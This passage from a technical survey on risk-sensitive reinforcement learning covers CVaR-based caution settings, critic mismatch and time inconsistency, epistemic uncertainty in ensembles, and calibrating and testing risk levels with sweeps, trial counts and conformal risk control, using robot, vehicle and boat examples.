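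| InferenceGuard | A safety constraint | Control of text generation | No, the weights stay fixed |
| Steering vector | A shift in attitude to risk | Internal activity | No, it is applied after training |

The evidence favours changing the model's weights when the risk setting is a number. Stating α in the prompt worked less well than weight corrections after the same training, and stating a confidence threshold hardly worked. Just adding a harm budget to the observations also worked poorly for Yao and colleagues' simulated robots. Prompts are better suited to written descriptions, because a language model already knows what the words mean before fine-tuning, but must learn what "α = 0.2" means almost entirely from the reward.

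## Why behaviour can depart from the setting

A policy can respond to its risk setting and still not do what the setting describes. Sometimes a lower α causes more accidents. The cause may be the critic's training, the use of the same α at every step, gaps in the training data, or the reward, and each needs a different fix.

### A critic trained on different behaviour

Tang and colleagues found that applying α only at run time doesn't work if the policy was trained risk-neutrally. The critic's predictions assume that the vehicle will behave risk-neutrally afterwards, but it won't when α is applied at every step.

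Suppose a vehicle with α = 0.25 can take a slow road, which always returns 5, or a fast one. The fast road is clear four days out of five and then returns 10. One day in five, fog comes down partway. Carrying on through the fog returns 10 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a collision, which returns −20, while turning back returns 1. A risk-neutral policy carries on, because the mean return is 7. Its critic therefore assigns the fast road a 2% chance of −20 and a 98% chance of 10. The worst quarter of that distribution averages 7.6, so the vehicle takes the fast road.

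When the fog comes, the vehicle applies α = 0.25 again. Carrying on now scores −2, so it turns back. Its actual returns are 1 on a fifth of days and 10 on the rest, so the worst quarter averages 2.8, which is worse than the slow road. A critic trained with α as an input would have predicted the 2.8, and the vehicle would have stayed off the fast road.

Zhang and colleagues showed how badly run-time settings can go wrong. They simulated a boat that had to reach a goal, using 11 sonar beams to detect obstacles but unable to sense vortices. The easy version had six obstacles and four vortices, and the hard version had ten obstacles and eight vortices. They ran each setting in 150 random layouts per version and counted leaving the area as a collision.

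Their baseline was a quantile critic like Choi and colleagues', but trained risk-neutrally and without α as an input. Their method, the preference-augmented quantile network, varies how the agent weighs the quantiles during training. At each decision that isn't purely random, the program draws weights that mostly fall on a few quantiles, so one choice may depend on the best outcomes and the next on the worst. It also draws weights to choose the next action when computing the critic's targets.

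These variations fade during training. Their size after t steps is about 5,000/t, so it falls below 1 after roughly 5,000 steps and to 0.01 after 500,000. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the critic's mean predictions disappears, so the critic converges to the risk-neutral solution, apart from a small error due to the limited number of quantiles. The agent gets varied early experience, but neither critic ends up predicting the returns of a consistently cautious policy.

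| Rule at run time | Baseline success, easy | New method success, easy | New method collisions, easy | Baseline success, hard | New method success, hard | New method collisions, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25 | 30.7% | 8.7% | 88.0% | 17.3% | 8.7% | 90.7% |
| α = 0.5 | 54.7% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 43.3% | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| α = 0.75 | 92.0% | 96.7% | 4.0% | 67.3% | 81.3% | 18.0% |
| α = 1 | 92.7% | 96.0% | 4.0% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 18.0% |

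The varied training made α = 0.5 usable, but α = 0.25 failed almost completely. At α = 1 in the easy task, 4% of runs ended in collision, so at least 84% of the worst quarter of runs avoided one. At α = 0.25, every run in the worst quarter failed. The risk-neutral setting therefore almost certainly did better on the measure that the cautious setting was meant to maximise, so excessive caution alone doesn't explain the failure.

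The few successful runs at α = 0.25 took 146 seconds on average, compared with 34 at α = 1, and used 39% less energy. The boat probably spent much of its time drifting, which is dangerous among vortices.

Zhang and colleagues blame the failure on CVaR, because α = 0.25 discards three quarters of the predicted quantiles. That may contribute, but a mismatch between the critic and the behaviour also explains another of their results. In a second task, with a simulated indoor drone, they trained the baseline with a random α in each episode, and its best fixed level was then 0.5. Their own method, which ends up risk-neutral, did best at α = 1. In both cases, the critic worked best at a risk level within the range it was trained on.

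Engineers can detect a mismatch at a given setting α by testing the policy at every setting and averaging the worst fraction α of the returns from each. If another setting has a higher average, the policy at α is not maximising the objective that α specifies. The remedy is to train both the policy and the critic with α as an input, over the whole range that operators will use.

### A robust rule in place of α

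Zhang and colleagues' own remedy is to stop choosing α at run time. For each action, their program looks for the weights on 64 predicted quantiles that give the lowest average, while staying close to equal weights:

Q(s, a) = the smallest value of Σ wₖqₖ, subject to Σ wₖ log(64wₖ) ≤ ρ.

Here qₖ is the k-th quantile, wₖ is its weight, and the weights sum to 1. The radius ρ limits how far the weights can move from 1/64 each. At ρ = 0 the score is the mean, and at large ρ it is the lowest quantile. Between these extremes, the weights that give the lowest score are proportional to exp(−λqₖ), so every quantile keeps some weight, unlike with CVaR. A short numerical search finds λ for each action. The calculation adds about 12 milliseconds.

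*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that makes ρ easier to interpret. The lowest mean within a radius of −log α equals a measure called entropic value-at-risk at level α. Like CVaR, this measure is the ordinary mean at α = 1. For the boat, Zhang and colleagues used ρ = 0.005, which corresponds to a level of 0.995 and is only slightly cautious. At the junction, this setting would count the 5% chance of a collision as about 7% and the 1% chance as about 2%. Creeping would score 5.8, slightly above the 5.6 for going, so the vehicle would creep.

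In the hard boat task, the robust rule raised success from the risk-neutral 82.7% to 86.7% and cut collisions from 18.0% to 13.3%, about seven fewer in 150 runs. In the easy task, success rose by only two runs. Under the robust rule, the drone reached its goal in 84.3% of runs and collided in 7.0%, almost the same as under the risk-neutral rule. The baseline's best success rate was 70.2%, but it collided slightly less often, in about 6% of runs.

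Zhang and colleagues ran these experiments only in simulation. They tuned ρ on separate validation scenarios and then kept it fixed; the drone's value was one-fiftieth of the boat's. They report results for only one radius per task, so it isn't clear that an operator could use ρ to choose between cautious and bold behaviour. A large ρ might well produce the same mismatch as α = 0.25, because the critic is still nearly risk-neutral.

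### Choices that reverse on arrival

Fixing the critic doesn't solve every problem on the foggy road. At the start, the plan to take the fast road and carry on through the fog scores 7.6, well above the slow road's 5. But the vehicle can't follow that plan, because once it is in the fog, turning back scores higher than carrying on. This is called time inconsistency, which means that the same measure at the same α ranks the same actions differently at different moments.

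A simpler example shows where the reversal comes from. Half the time, an episode returns −10 whatever the agent does. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a sure 2 and a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 10. The risk setting is α = 0.75.

| When the agent judges | Level | Score of the sure 2 | Score of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.75 | −6.00 | −6.67 | Sure 2 |
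| On arrival at the choice | 0.75 | 2.00 | 3.33 | Gamble |
| On arrival, with an updated level | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.00 | Sure 2 |

Out of a hundred episodes, the worst 75 include all 50 that return −10 and 25 of the others. With the sure option, those 25 return 2 each, so the average is (−500 + 50)/75 = −6. With the gamble, those 25 return 0 each, so the average is −500/75 = −6.67. The gamble's wins of 10 fall outside the worst 75, so they don't affect the average.

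On arrival, the agent no longer needs to consider the episodes that returned −10. At α = 0.75, the average for the gamble now includes all of its zeros and half of its wins, and rises to 3.33. The agent therefore takes the gamble, although doing so gives the lower score when measured from the start.

To keep to the plan, the agent has to update its level. The original worst 75 episodes included 25 of the 50 in which the agent gets to choose, so the right level there is 25/50 = 0.5. At that level the gamble scores 0, so the agent takes the sure 2. All 50 episodes in the unlucky half were among the worst 75, so the level there becomes 1. The two updated levels average 0.75, the starting level.

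An agent that follows this plan becomes more cautious after good luck and risk-neutral after bad luck. An operator might think it was malfunctioning, or might prefer the opposite behaviour. CVaR of the whole trip may not be the right objective for a vehicle that is meant to be more careful after a near miss.

### Static and iterated objectives

A static objective applies the risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode. An iterated objective, often called dynamic, applies the measure at the last step, treats the resulting score as a sure return, applies the measure again one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Delage (2025) says in the slides for *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making* that static measures are easy to interpret but can be inconsistent over time, while iterated ones are consistent but can be hard to interpret.

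In the example, the iterated score of the gamble is 3.33 on arrival and −5.56 from the start, compared with −6 for the sure option. The agent plans to gamble and then does so. But −5.56 isn't the average of the worst 75% of possible outcomes, so an operator can learn little from it.

The gap can grow with the length of the task. Over ten coin tosses that each win or lose 1 point, the worst half of all sequences loses 2.46 points on average. Iterated CVaR at α = 0.5 is calculated as if every toss loses, so its score is −10, an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,024.

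Most risk-conditioned policies, including the one in Choi and colleagues' robot, instead predict the distribution of all future returns and apply the original α to it at every step. Moghimi and Ku (2025) point out in *Beyond CVaR* that the resulting policy is optimal for neither a static nor an iterated objective. In the example, such an agent ends up taking the gamble, with a static score of −6.67. In practice, a vehicle with this fault may start a manoeuvre and then abandon it, although nothing unforeseen has happened.

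### Keeping the original plan

One remedy uses the formula for CVaR that contains a threshold η. Once η is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the average shortfall below it, so it can plan one step at a time. It must track the reward collected so far, because the final shortfall depends on it. In the example, the right threshold is 2. When the agent reaches the choice, the sure option leaves no shortfall, while the gamble falls 2 short half the time, so the agent keeps to its plan.

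Adding such information to the observations is called state augmentation. The total reward so far can take a very wide range of values, so planning with it takes a lot of computation, and the program also has to find the right η for each α. In 2015, Chow, Tamar and colleagues therefore proposed tracking the updated level instead, because it always lies between 0 and 1. They believed a single calculation would then give the best policy for every starting level.

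Hau and colleagues showed that this method can fail no matter how finely it divides the risk levels. It scores a fixed policy correctly, but its scores can be wrong when it searches over policies. In their counterexample, α is 0.5 and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent chooses between a certain return of 0 and a gamble that returns −50 with a probability of 40% and 100 otherwise. The second state always returns 10.

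- With the sure 0, the worst half of all cases averages 0.
- With the gamble, the worst half averages −14.

The best achievable score is therefore 0, but the method computes 4. It tries every way of dividing the worst half of cases between the two states, and finds the agent's best action for each division separately. The sure 0 gives a score above 4 when the first state gets less than 60% of the weight, and the gamble gives a score above 4 when that state gets more, so the lowest score over all divisions is 4. But a real policy can't achieve this score, because it has to commit to one action before anyone knows which cases will turn out worst. The error undermines several later algorithms built on the same idea, though not methods that track the reward collected so far.

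*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) proves that a policy that sees only the state and the updated risk level can't always be optimal for every starting level α, however it is calculated. In the paper's example, the best action in one state is different for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but all three lead to the same updated level, 0.5, in that state. The policy therefore can't choose a different action for each starting level.

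Godbout and Durand conclude that practitioners should train policies for particular risk levels, but their proof doesn't rule out every risk-conditioned policy. A network that also receives the starting α can distinguish the three cases. If it received the reward collected so far and the time step as well, it would have the information it needs in general, though training might still fail to find the best policy.

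Moghimi and Ku offer an algorithm that tracks the reward so far and works for more than CVaR. It covers spectral risk measures, which are weighted mixtures of CVaRs at different levels and include the cautious power law. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. It takes the return distribution of the current policy from the start of the task and uses its quantiles to build a curve that penalises shortfalls below them.
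2. It trains a policy to maximise the average value of that curve. The network receives the state, the discounted reward so far and the current discount factor.

The score provably never falls from one round to the next, assuming that each round finds the best policy for its curve, but it may settle below the best possible score. In a simulated trading task, the algorithm's CVaR at α = 0.5 was 0.27, compared with 0.14 for an agent that applied the same level at every step. At α = 0.2, the simpler agent did slightly better, with −0.17 against −0.21, so correcting the inconsistency doesn't always produce a visible gain. The algorithm also trains a specialist policy for one chosen risk measure, so it would need stochastic risk preferences to serve an operator who wants several.

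The method also gives a formula for the updated level. This level is the probability, given events so far, that the final return will be no higher than the original α-quantile, apart from a correction for distributions where single values have positive probability. In one of Moghimi and Ku's worked examples, a starting level of 0.4 rises to 0.5 after one possible first step and falls to 0.25 after another. Displaying the updated level could help an operator understand why a policy is behaving more or less cautiously than before.

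### Chance and ignorance

The critic's return distribution describes randomness in the training environment (aleatoric uncertainty) but not uncertainty due to limited training data (epistemic uncertainty). A critic trained on few icy roads may therefore predict a narrow range of good returns for driving on ice, and the vehicle will then speed up at any α.

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) applies CVaR to both randomness in outcomes and uncertainty from limited data. It trains several critics on the same data from different starting values. The critics usually agree about familiar situations, where the data correct their errors, and tend to disagree about unfamiliar ones. *RACER* blends their predicted distributions into one and computes CVaR on the result.

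Blending the critics' predictions before computing CVaR can give a lower score than averaging their separate CVaRs. Suppose four of five critics predict no chance of a collision from going at the junction, and the fifth predicts a 25% chance. At α = 0.1, the separate CVaRs are 10 for each of the four and −50 for the fifth, so they average −2. Blending the predictions first gives a 5% chance of a collision and a CVaR of −20. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the blended score is never higher than the average of the separate scores, so disagreement among the critics can only make the policy more cautious.

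As a further safeguard, the critics' training rewards uncertain predictions for actions outside the current speed limit, so that the critics don't make confident predictions about speeds the car hasn't tried. The speed limit also starts low and rises only when the CVaR score favours going faster.

They tested the method on an off-road car a tenth of normal size, which learned to drive a figure-eight course outdoors. It had two failures during training, neither above 2 metres per second. With a standard method the car had four, two of them above that speed. The risk-averse car also ended up faster, at 3.32 metres per second compared with 2.92. A difference of two failures could easily be luck, but the simulations had many more:

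| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Final speed, flat | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Final speed, bumpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 287 | 5.87 m/s | 363 | 4.23 m/s |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 m/s | 100 | 4.59 m/s |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 m/s | 165 | 4.60 m/s |
| RACER without the adaptive speed limit | 108 | 6.92 m/s | 152 | 4.67 m/s |

Across five training runs of 250,000 steps, accounting for the critics' epistemic uncertainty cut rollovers by an average of about 40% compared with the same system without it. In one simulated rollover, only one critic predicted the danger. The mean of the critics' blended prediction stayed high, but its CVaR dropped sharply.

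Stachowicz and Levine define α in the opposite direction, so their preferred value of about 0.9 is 0.1 here. Performance fell steeply at 0.05 and below. They trained each policy at one fixed level and aimed to reduce accidents during learning, so the experiments don't show that the method improves an adjustable policy after training. The method also requires some actions known to be safe, such as driving slowly, and they don't present it as a guarantee of safety.

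Critics trained on the same data can also make the same errors. If the camera can't distinguish black ice from wet tarmac, they may all rate a dangerous speed highly. Accidents that cluster in unfamiliar conditions while the critics' predictions remain confident are a sign of this problem. Adding more critics can't fix it, but more varied training data can help.

### How far CVaR protects against a wrong model

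CVaR gives some protection against a wrong model even with a single critic. Godbout and Durand set out the standard result that CVaR is also a worst-case mean:

CVaR(α) = the smallest value of E[ξZ], over all ξ with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

Here ξ is a multiplier on the probability of each outcome. An imaginary opponent may make any outcome up to 1/α times as likely, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. In 2015, Chow and colleagues linked this to errors in a model of the world. Hau and colleagues' correction doesn't affect this link, because the formula holds for any fixed policy.

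At the junction, creeping has a CVaR of 5.86 at α = 0.5. Therefore, if no outcome is more than twice as likely in the real world as in training, the mean return from creeping will be at least 5.86 there. This condition allows the chance of a collision, for instance, to rise from 1% in training to as much as 2% in the real world.

The guarantee doesn't cover events that never happened in training, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero. If no simulated cyclist ever rode on the wrong side of the road, no value of α prepares the vehicle for one. The guarantee also assumes that the return of each outcome stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a collision that does more damage than any in training. And it applies to the mean return, so it doesn't limit how bad a single trip can be.

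The limit of 1/α applies to a whole sequence of events, not to each step. In a task with 100 steps, α = 0.5 allows the probabilities at each step to rise by only about 0.7% if all the errors are in the same direction, because 1.007¹⁰⁰ is about 2. Even α = 0.1 allows only about 2.3% per step. A simulator that slightly underestimates how often drivers fail to brake could exceed the limit over a long journey.

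Finally, the formula uses the CVaR of the whole return. A policy that applies α = 0.5 at every step may not have the CVaR that its critic predicts. Engineers who want to rely on the bound should estimate CVaR from the returns of complete episodes.

### Harm that the reward leaves out

A risk measure is computed only from returns, so two outcomes with the same return count equally, even if one of them hurts somebody. Lowering α therefore can't protect against a harm that the reward omits.

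A more cautious setting can make a harm more common if the designers never penalised it. Suppose the vehicle blocks a cycle path when it creeps at a junction, and blocking the path carries no penalty. At α = 0.9 the vehicle goes without blocking the path, but it collides in 5% of crossings. At α = 0.5 it creeps, which cuts collisions to 1% but blocks the path at every crossing. At α = 0.25 it waits, and both harms disappear. An operator who tracked only the collision rate would see it fall with each reduction in α and miss that α = 0.5 is the worst setting for cyclists.

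The other kinds of risk setting, penalty weights and harm budgets, have the same weakness because they apply only to the harms that the program counts. Training several critics doesn't help either, because they all learn to predict the same incomplete return, and their predictions can match perfectly even when an action is harmful.

The clearest sign that the reward omits a harm is an incident that people consider serious but that has an ordinary return in the log. A harm may also be missing if its rate stays the same or moves erratically as α changes. Engineers can fix this by adding the harm to the reward, or giving it a budget, and training again. This can shift the behaviour at every α, as raising the collision penalty did at the junction, so they can't assume that the old settings still give the same level of caution.

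### Caution that stops the task

A policy can be too cautious even when the reward includes every relevant harm and the critic is accurate. Doing nothing often has a narrow range of returns, so at a low enough α it may score higher than any useful action. For example, Tang and colleagues' merging car usually neither crashed nor merged at α = 0.02. Excessive caution produces low rates of both harm and success. Zhang and colleagues' boat also rarely succeeded at its most cautious setting, but it crashed constantly, which points to a mismatch rather than excessive caution.

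Raising α is the simplest remedy. If inaction does harm, as when a stopped car blocks a junction, the reward should include a penalty for it.

Low levels of α can also make a task harder to learn. An agent that trains only on its worst outcomes gets no credit for occasional successes, so it may never learn to succeed reliably. Moghimi and Ku cite earlier work that calls this "blindness to success". They saw signs of it when they trained separate policies for different objectives in a simulated lunar lander with wind.

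| Training objective | Mean return | Average of the worst half | Average of the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27.4 | 10.2 | −8.1 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 23.3 | 4.1 | −12.3 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 22.3 | 3.4 | −13.5 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 0.2 | 31.7 | 14.2 | −2.9 |

The policy trained for the worst fifth of outcomes did worse in that fifth than the policy trained for the mean, and the mixture did best on all three measures. The standard deviations across training runs ranged from 11 to 21 points, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, some weight on good outcomes plausibly helps an agent learn.

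Mixing the mean with CVaR can also prevent inaction when learning isn't the problem. At the junction, waiting scores 5 and creeping scores 4.15 under CVaR at 0.2, so the vehicle waits. With equal weight on the mean and on CVaR at 0.2, creeping scores 5.29 and going scores 1, so the vehicle creeps. It creeps at any CVaR share between about 6% and 63%, goes if the share is lower, and waits if it is higher.

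## Testing and calibrating the setting

Engineers find these faults by running the policy at many settings and counting the outcomes, because the faults can't be seen from the risk setting alone. Operators can use the same counts to get the harm rate at each setting.

### Running a sweep

A sweep takes one trained policy through the same test scenarios at a series of settings.

1. List scenarios that training didn't use, and fix the random seed of each one, so that the same pedestrian steps out at the same moment at every setting.
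2. Choose the settings. They should include values used in training, values between those, and at least one beyond each end of the range if the policy accepts it.
3. Run every scenario at every setting, and record harm, task success, time taken and inaction separately.
4. Run specialist policies through the same scenarios, at least for the two ends of the range.
5. Repeat the sweep under changed conditions, such as lower friction, a slower sensor or denser traffic.
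6. Choose a setting, then measure its harm rate again on fresh scenarios.

Fixed seeds make small differences between settings easier to detect. Suppose a policy collides in 20 of 1,000 scenarios at one setting and in 12 of 1,000 at a more cautious one. If the settings were tested on different scenarios, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. If they were tested on the same scenarios, 11 might cause a collision at both settings. The policy would then collide only at the bolder setting in nine scenarios and only at the more cautious setting in one. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time.

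The four records have to stay separate because a single score can hide a policy that does nothing, like the merging car that rarely crashed because it rarely merged. Time taken can also mislead, because a cautious policy that abandons the hardest trips may lower its average time over completed trips while becoming less useful.

Each specialist needs several training runs because luck in training can matter as much as the setting. The fresh scenarios in the last step correct for luck in the sweep. The setting that looked best there probably got somewhat easier scenarios than it will get later, so its rate in the sweep is likely too low.

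### Four properties to check

| Property | Measure | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Harm rate at the boldest setting divided by the rate at the most cautious | The ratio is close to 1, so the policy ignores the setting |
| Monotonicity | Largest rise in harm from any setting to a more cautious one | An operator asks for more caution and gets more collisions |
| Smoothness | Largest change in harm between neighbouring settings, as a share of the whole range | One small step produces most of the change |
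| Stability | Harm rate in changed conditions divided by the normal rate, at the same setting | The rate multiplies, or the settings change order |

The collision rate of the vehicle at the junction changes monotonically with α, but not smoothly. It ranges from 0% to 5%, and four of those five percentage points come from moving α from 0.80 to 0.82. A coarse sweep would show a large difference in collision rate between two neighbouring settings, but not where between them the jump occurs. Repeatedly adding settings where the difference is largest would locate it.

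A test of monotonicity should measure the worst reversal as well as the overall trend. If harm falls at nine steps towards caution and triples at the tenth, the correlation between setting and harm may still look good. Small samples can create reversals, so engineers should rerun the two settings involved with more scenarios before attributing a reversal to the policy.

### Two sweeps from 2026

Zhang, Shu and Mo (2026), in *SafeMind*, describe a controller for four-legged robots with an adjustable caution parameter, κ. It isn't a risk-conditioned policy, because κ acts through a rule at run time and not through training over many values. The controller tracks a safety margin h, which is positive while the robot is safe, and allows only commands that satisfy

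expected rate of change of h + gain × h − κσ > 0.

Here σ is the uncertainty in how the margin will change, measured as a standard deviation. A larger κ therefore demands more room wherever the robot is unsure of its footing. The sweep gave these results:

| κ | Time steps in violation | Energy (relative) | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82% | 0.91 | 2.4 cm |
| 1.5 | 0.93% | 0.95 | 2.7 cm |
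| 3 | 0.58% | 0.96 | 2.9 cm |
| 5 | 0.41% | 1.04 | 3.3 cm |

Violations fall at every step, by a factor of 4.4 overall, but the gains shrink quickly. Raising the setting from 0.5 to 3 cuts the violation rate by 1.24 percentage points and uses about 5% more energy, while raising it from 3 to 5 cuts the rate by only 0.17 points and uses about 8% more. The table gives no confidence intervals for the violation rates, so the last gain is the least certain.

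Changes in test conditions affected violations at least as much as κ did. When Zhang, Shu and Mo raised the level of disturbance and model error from 0% to 35%, the violation rate rose from 0.3% to 3.1%. Slowing the control loop to 50 updates a second gave a rate of 3.02%, well above that of the least cautious κ in the sweep. Violations grew faster at higher disturbance levels, with an increase of 0.8 points from 15% to 25% and 1.4 points from 25% to 35%, although the researchers describe the growth as slower than linear. They let the controller adapt κ during these tests, so the results don't show whether fixed settings would keep their order.

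A rate counted per time step doesn't show how unsafe steps are spread across episodes. A 20-second episode at 200 updates a second has 4,000 time steps, so a rate of 0.58% means about 23 unsafe steps per episode on average. That could be a brief lapse in every episode, or one episode in 170 that is unsafe from start to finish. Because steps within an episode depend on each other, a confidence interval should treat each episode as one sample.

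*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a less orderly sweep. Its controller, tested on simulated insulin dosing and navigation, predicts the risk that each possible action will soon cause a safety violation. Two numbers determine how cautious it is. During training, the program multiplies the predicted risk by a penalty coefficient and subtracts the result from the reward. During operation, the controller discards every action whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, and takes the least risky action if none remain.

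When Liu, Chen and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient from 0 to 1, neither task reward nor safety cost moved steadily in one direction. They explain that the coefficient only shapes the reward, while the threshold still decides which actions the controller may take. Each value of the coefficient also requires a newly trained agent, so random variation between training runs adds noise. They still describe the coefficient as a control for conservatism, but this is at best a loose trend, and raising the coefficient slightly could produce a less safe agent.

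As expected, higher thresholds let riskier insulin doses through and increased the time that simulated patients spent with low blood sugar. But the threshold, like α, is not a harm rate. At the default threshold of 0.25, ten simulated adults spent 4.2% of the time with low blood sugar, while ten simulated adolescents spent 11.2%. Although patients varied widely within both groups, a calibration for adults can't be assumed to hold for adolescents.

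### How many trials a claim needs

One hundred trials without a collision rule out, at 95% confidence, only collision rates above about 3%. If the true collision rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no collisions in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At n = 100, a robot that collides on 2.95% of trips, or about once in 34, still has a 5% chance of finishing without a collision.

For small collision rates, the 95% upper confidence bound after n collision-free trials is close to 3/n. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 2,995 collision-free trials, and a claim of 1 in a million takes about 3 million. Each collision during the test raises the number of trials needed.

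| Collisions in the test | Trials to support 1 in 1,000 | Trials to support 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6,300 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10,500 | 10.5 million |

At twelve minutes each, three million deliveries would take 100 robots about eight months, running day and night. A simulator can produce that many runs, but the bound then applies only to simulated deliveries and does not account for how often the simulator is wrong.

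Robots that meet the claim also often fail the smallest test. A robot with a true collision rate of 1 in 2,000, half the rate the claim allows, would complete 2,995 trials without a collision only 22% of the time. Allowing five collisions in about 10,500 trials raises its chance of passing to 57%.

In *SafeMind*, Zhang, Shu and Mo tested their controller on four kinds of rare disturbance, including a hard push and a sudden loss of grip, and saw no failures in 200 episodes of each. The upper bound on the failure rate for each disturbance is therefore 1.5%. This supports their finding that the controller did better than older ones, which failed in 3–8% of episodes, but it is far from showing that failures are rare enough for work around people.

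### Conformal risk control

After a sweep has measured the harm rate at each setting, someone has to choose a setting. Choosing the boldest one that looked safe favours settings that did well in the test by chance. Conformal risk control is a rule for making this choice with a guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) for adjusting the output of a prediction model.

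Let c be a caution level, with higher values more cautious, and let Lᵢ(c) be the loss in test case i at that level, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. B is the largest possible loss and ε is the tolerance, which plays the same role as a harm budget. With n test cases, the rule picks the least cautious c for which

(L₁(c) + L₂(c) + … + Lₙ(c) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The expected loss in the next case is then at most ε. With 999 test crossings and a tolerance of 1%, the rule accepts a level with up to nine collisions, because (9 + 1)/1,000 = 1%.

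The rule adds B, the largest possible loss, because the loss on the next case is unknown. If the next case comes from the same source as the test cases, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. An average loss of at most ε over all of them therefore means the next case's expected loss is also at most ε.

The guarantee requires bounded losses, a most cautious level that is known to meet the tolerance, and test cases that are exchangeable with future ones, meaning that their order carries no information. The loss must also never rise with caution in any single case. This condition is hard to meet for a vehicle, because hesitating halfway across a junction can cause a collision that going at once would have avoided. The rule also needs each case's loss at every caution level, which means replaying the same crossing at each level, and this is possible only in a simulator.

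"Expected" here means an average over the choice of test cases as well as the next case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so an individual calibration can come out too bold. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the rule to keep the share of polyp pixels missed by an image model to at most 10% on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, the model missed more than 10% in about 45% of the splits, although some of that spread comes from the limited number of images used for checking. Because the guarantee only has to hold on average, 999 clean trials are enough here for a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, whereas 95% confidence takes 2,995.

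Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if more caution sometimes increases the loss, the original rule can let the expected loss come arbitrarily close to B. Their simplest repair replaces each loss at level c with the worst loss at c or any more cautious level. This restores the guarantee but can make the chosen level very conservative. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof can instead rely on stability, meaning that the selected level barely changes when one test case changes.

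Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, apply the idea to policies. They start with a safe policy and a more ambitious, untested one, and blend them by capping how much more often the new policy may take any action:

blended probability ∝ the smaller of (new probability) and (β × safe probability).

Suppose the safe policy at the junction waits 90% of the time, creeps 8% and goes 2%, with a collision rate of 0.18%. The new policy waits 10% of the time, creeps 20% and goes 70%, with a collision rate of 3.7%. With β = 2, the blend waits 33% of the time, creeps 53% and goes 13%, and its collision rate is 1.2%.

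Data from the safe policy are enough to estimate that rate before anyone tries the blend. Going is 6.7 times as common in the blend as in the safe policy, so each recorded case of going counts 6.7 times. The program raises β from the safe end and stops before the first value whose estimated risk, with an allowance for the unseen next case, exceeds the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues prove a limit on expected loss, with a small extra term for how much the chosen β depends on any one record. The limit applies to the average over all situations, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular crossing is safe, and β must be recalibrated if the mix of situations changes.

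### Choosing a policy with high probability

Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, replaced the limit on the average with a limit on how often the choice itself is wrong. The user supplies a tolerance ε, a failure probability δ, a finite list of candidate values for a policy parameter, an upper limit B on the loss, and records of past decisions along with the policies that made them. The user must also supply a fallback policy whose risk is already known to be at most ε. Each round then has these steps:

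1. Update the main policy on half of the data, and build one candidate policy for each value of the parameter. The parameter might be a temperature that makes the policy's choices more or less random.
2. Estimate each candidate's risk from the other half of the data. The estimate is a weighted average of past losses that gives more weight to decisions the candidate would be likely to make. It also includes one imaginary future case with the worst loss, B.
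3. Work out a safety margin by randomly perturbing the records' contributions many times and noting the largest resulting error across all candidates. The margin is the level that these errors stay below in a share 1 − δ of the repeats.
4. Keep the candidates whose estimated risk plus the margin is at most ε.
5. Deploy one of them according to a rule fixed in advance. If none remains, deploy the fallback policy.
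6. Add the new decisions and their losses to the data.

With a tolerance of 1% and a margin of 0.3 points, for example, a candidate with an estimated risk of 0.6% passes and one with 0.8% fails. The margin has to be wide enough for all the candidates together. If each of 20 candidates had an independent 5% chance of looking safer than it was, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did, and a rule that favours bold candidates would tend to pick it.

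The guarantee limits the probability of deploying a policy with risk above ε to at most δ in the limit, as the amount of data grows. Unlike the guarantee from conformal risk control, it may not hold for a particular number of records. The guarantee also applies to each round separately, so with δ = 0.1, a system that updates its policy 100 times could exceed the tolerance in about ten rounds without contradicting it.

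The proof assumes that situations arrive independently from an unchanging source, and that every policy gives every action some minimum probability. A controller that always takes its highest-scoring action violates the second assumption. The method also assumes that the fallback is safe, so the fallback needs to be chosen carefully. For example, stopping is an obvious fallback for a delivery robot but is unsafe in the middle of a road.

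Guo and colleagues tested the method on cancer diagnosis, stock selection and multiple-choice safety questions that a language model could decline to answer. It had the lowest risk of the methods they compared, and in repeated runs it stayed within the tolerance about as often as intended. Guo and colleagues list safe exploration in reinforcement learning as future work. All of the tasks they tested consist of single decisions, so applying the method to a robot would mean treating a whole trip as one decision, which nobody has yet shown to work.

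### When conditions shift for an agent that uses tools

A language-model agent that searches for documents and calls other programs can fail before it writes its answer. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, therefore calibrate the whole run. Their method gives each step a risk score between 0 and 1 and combines the scores as

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₖ).

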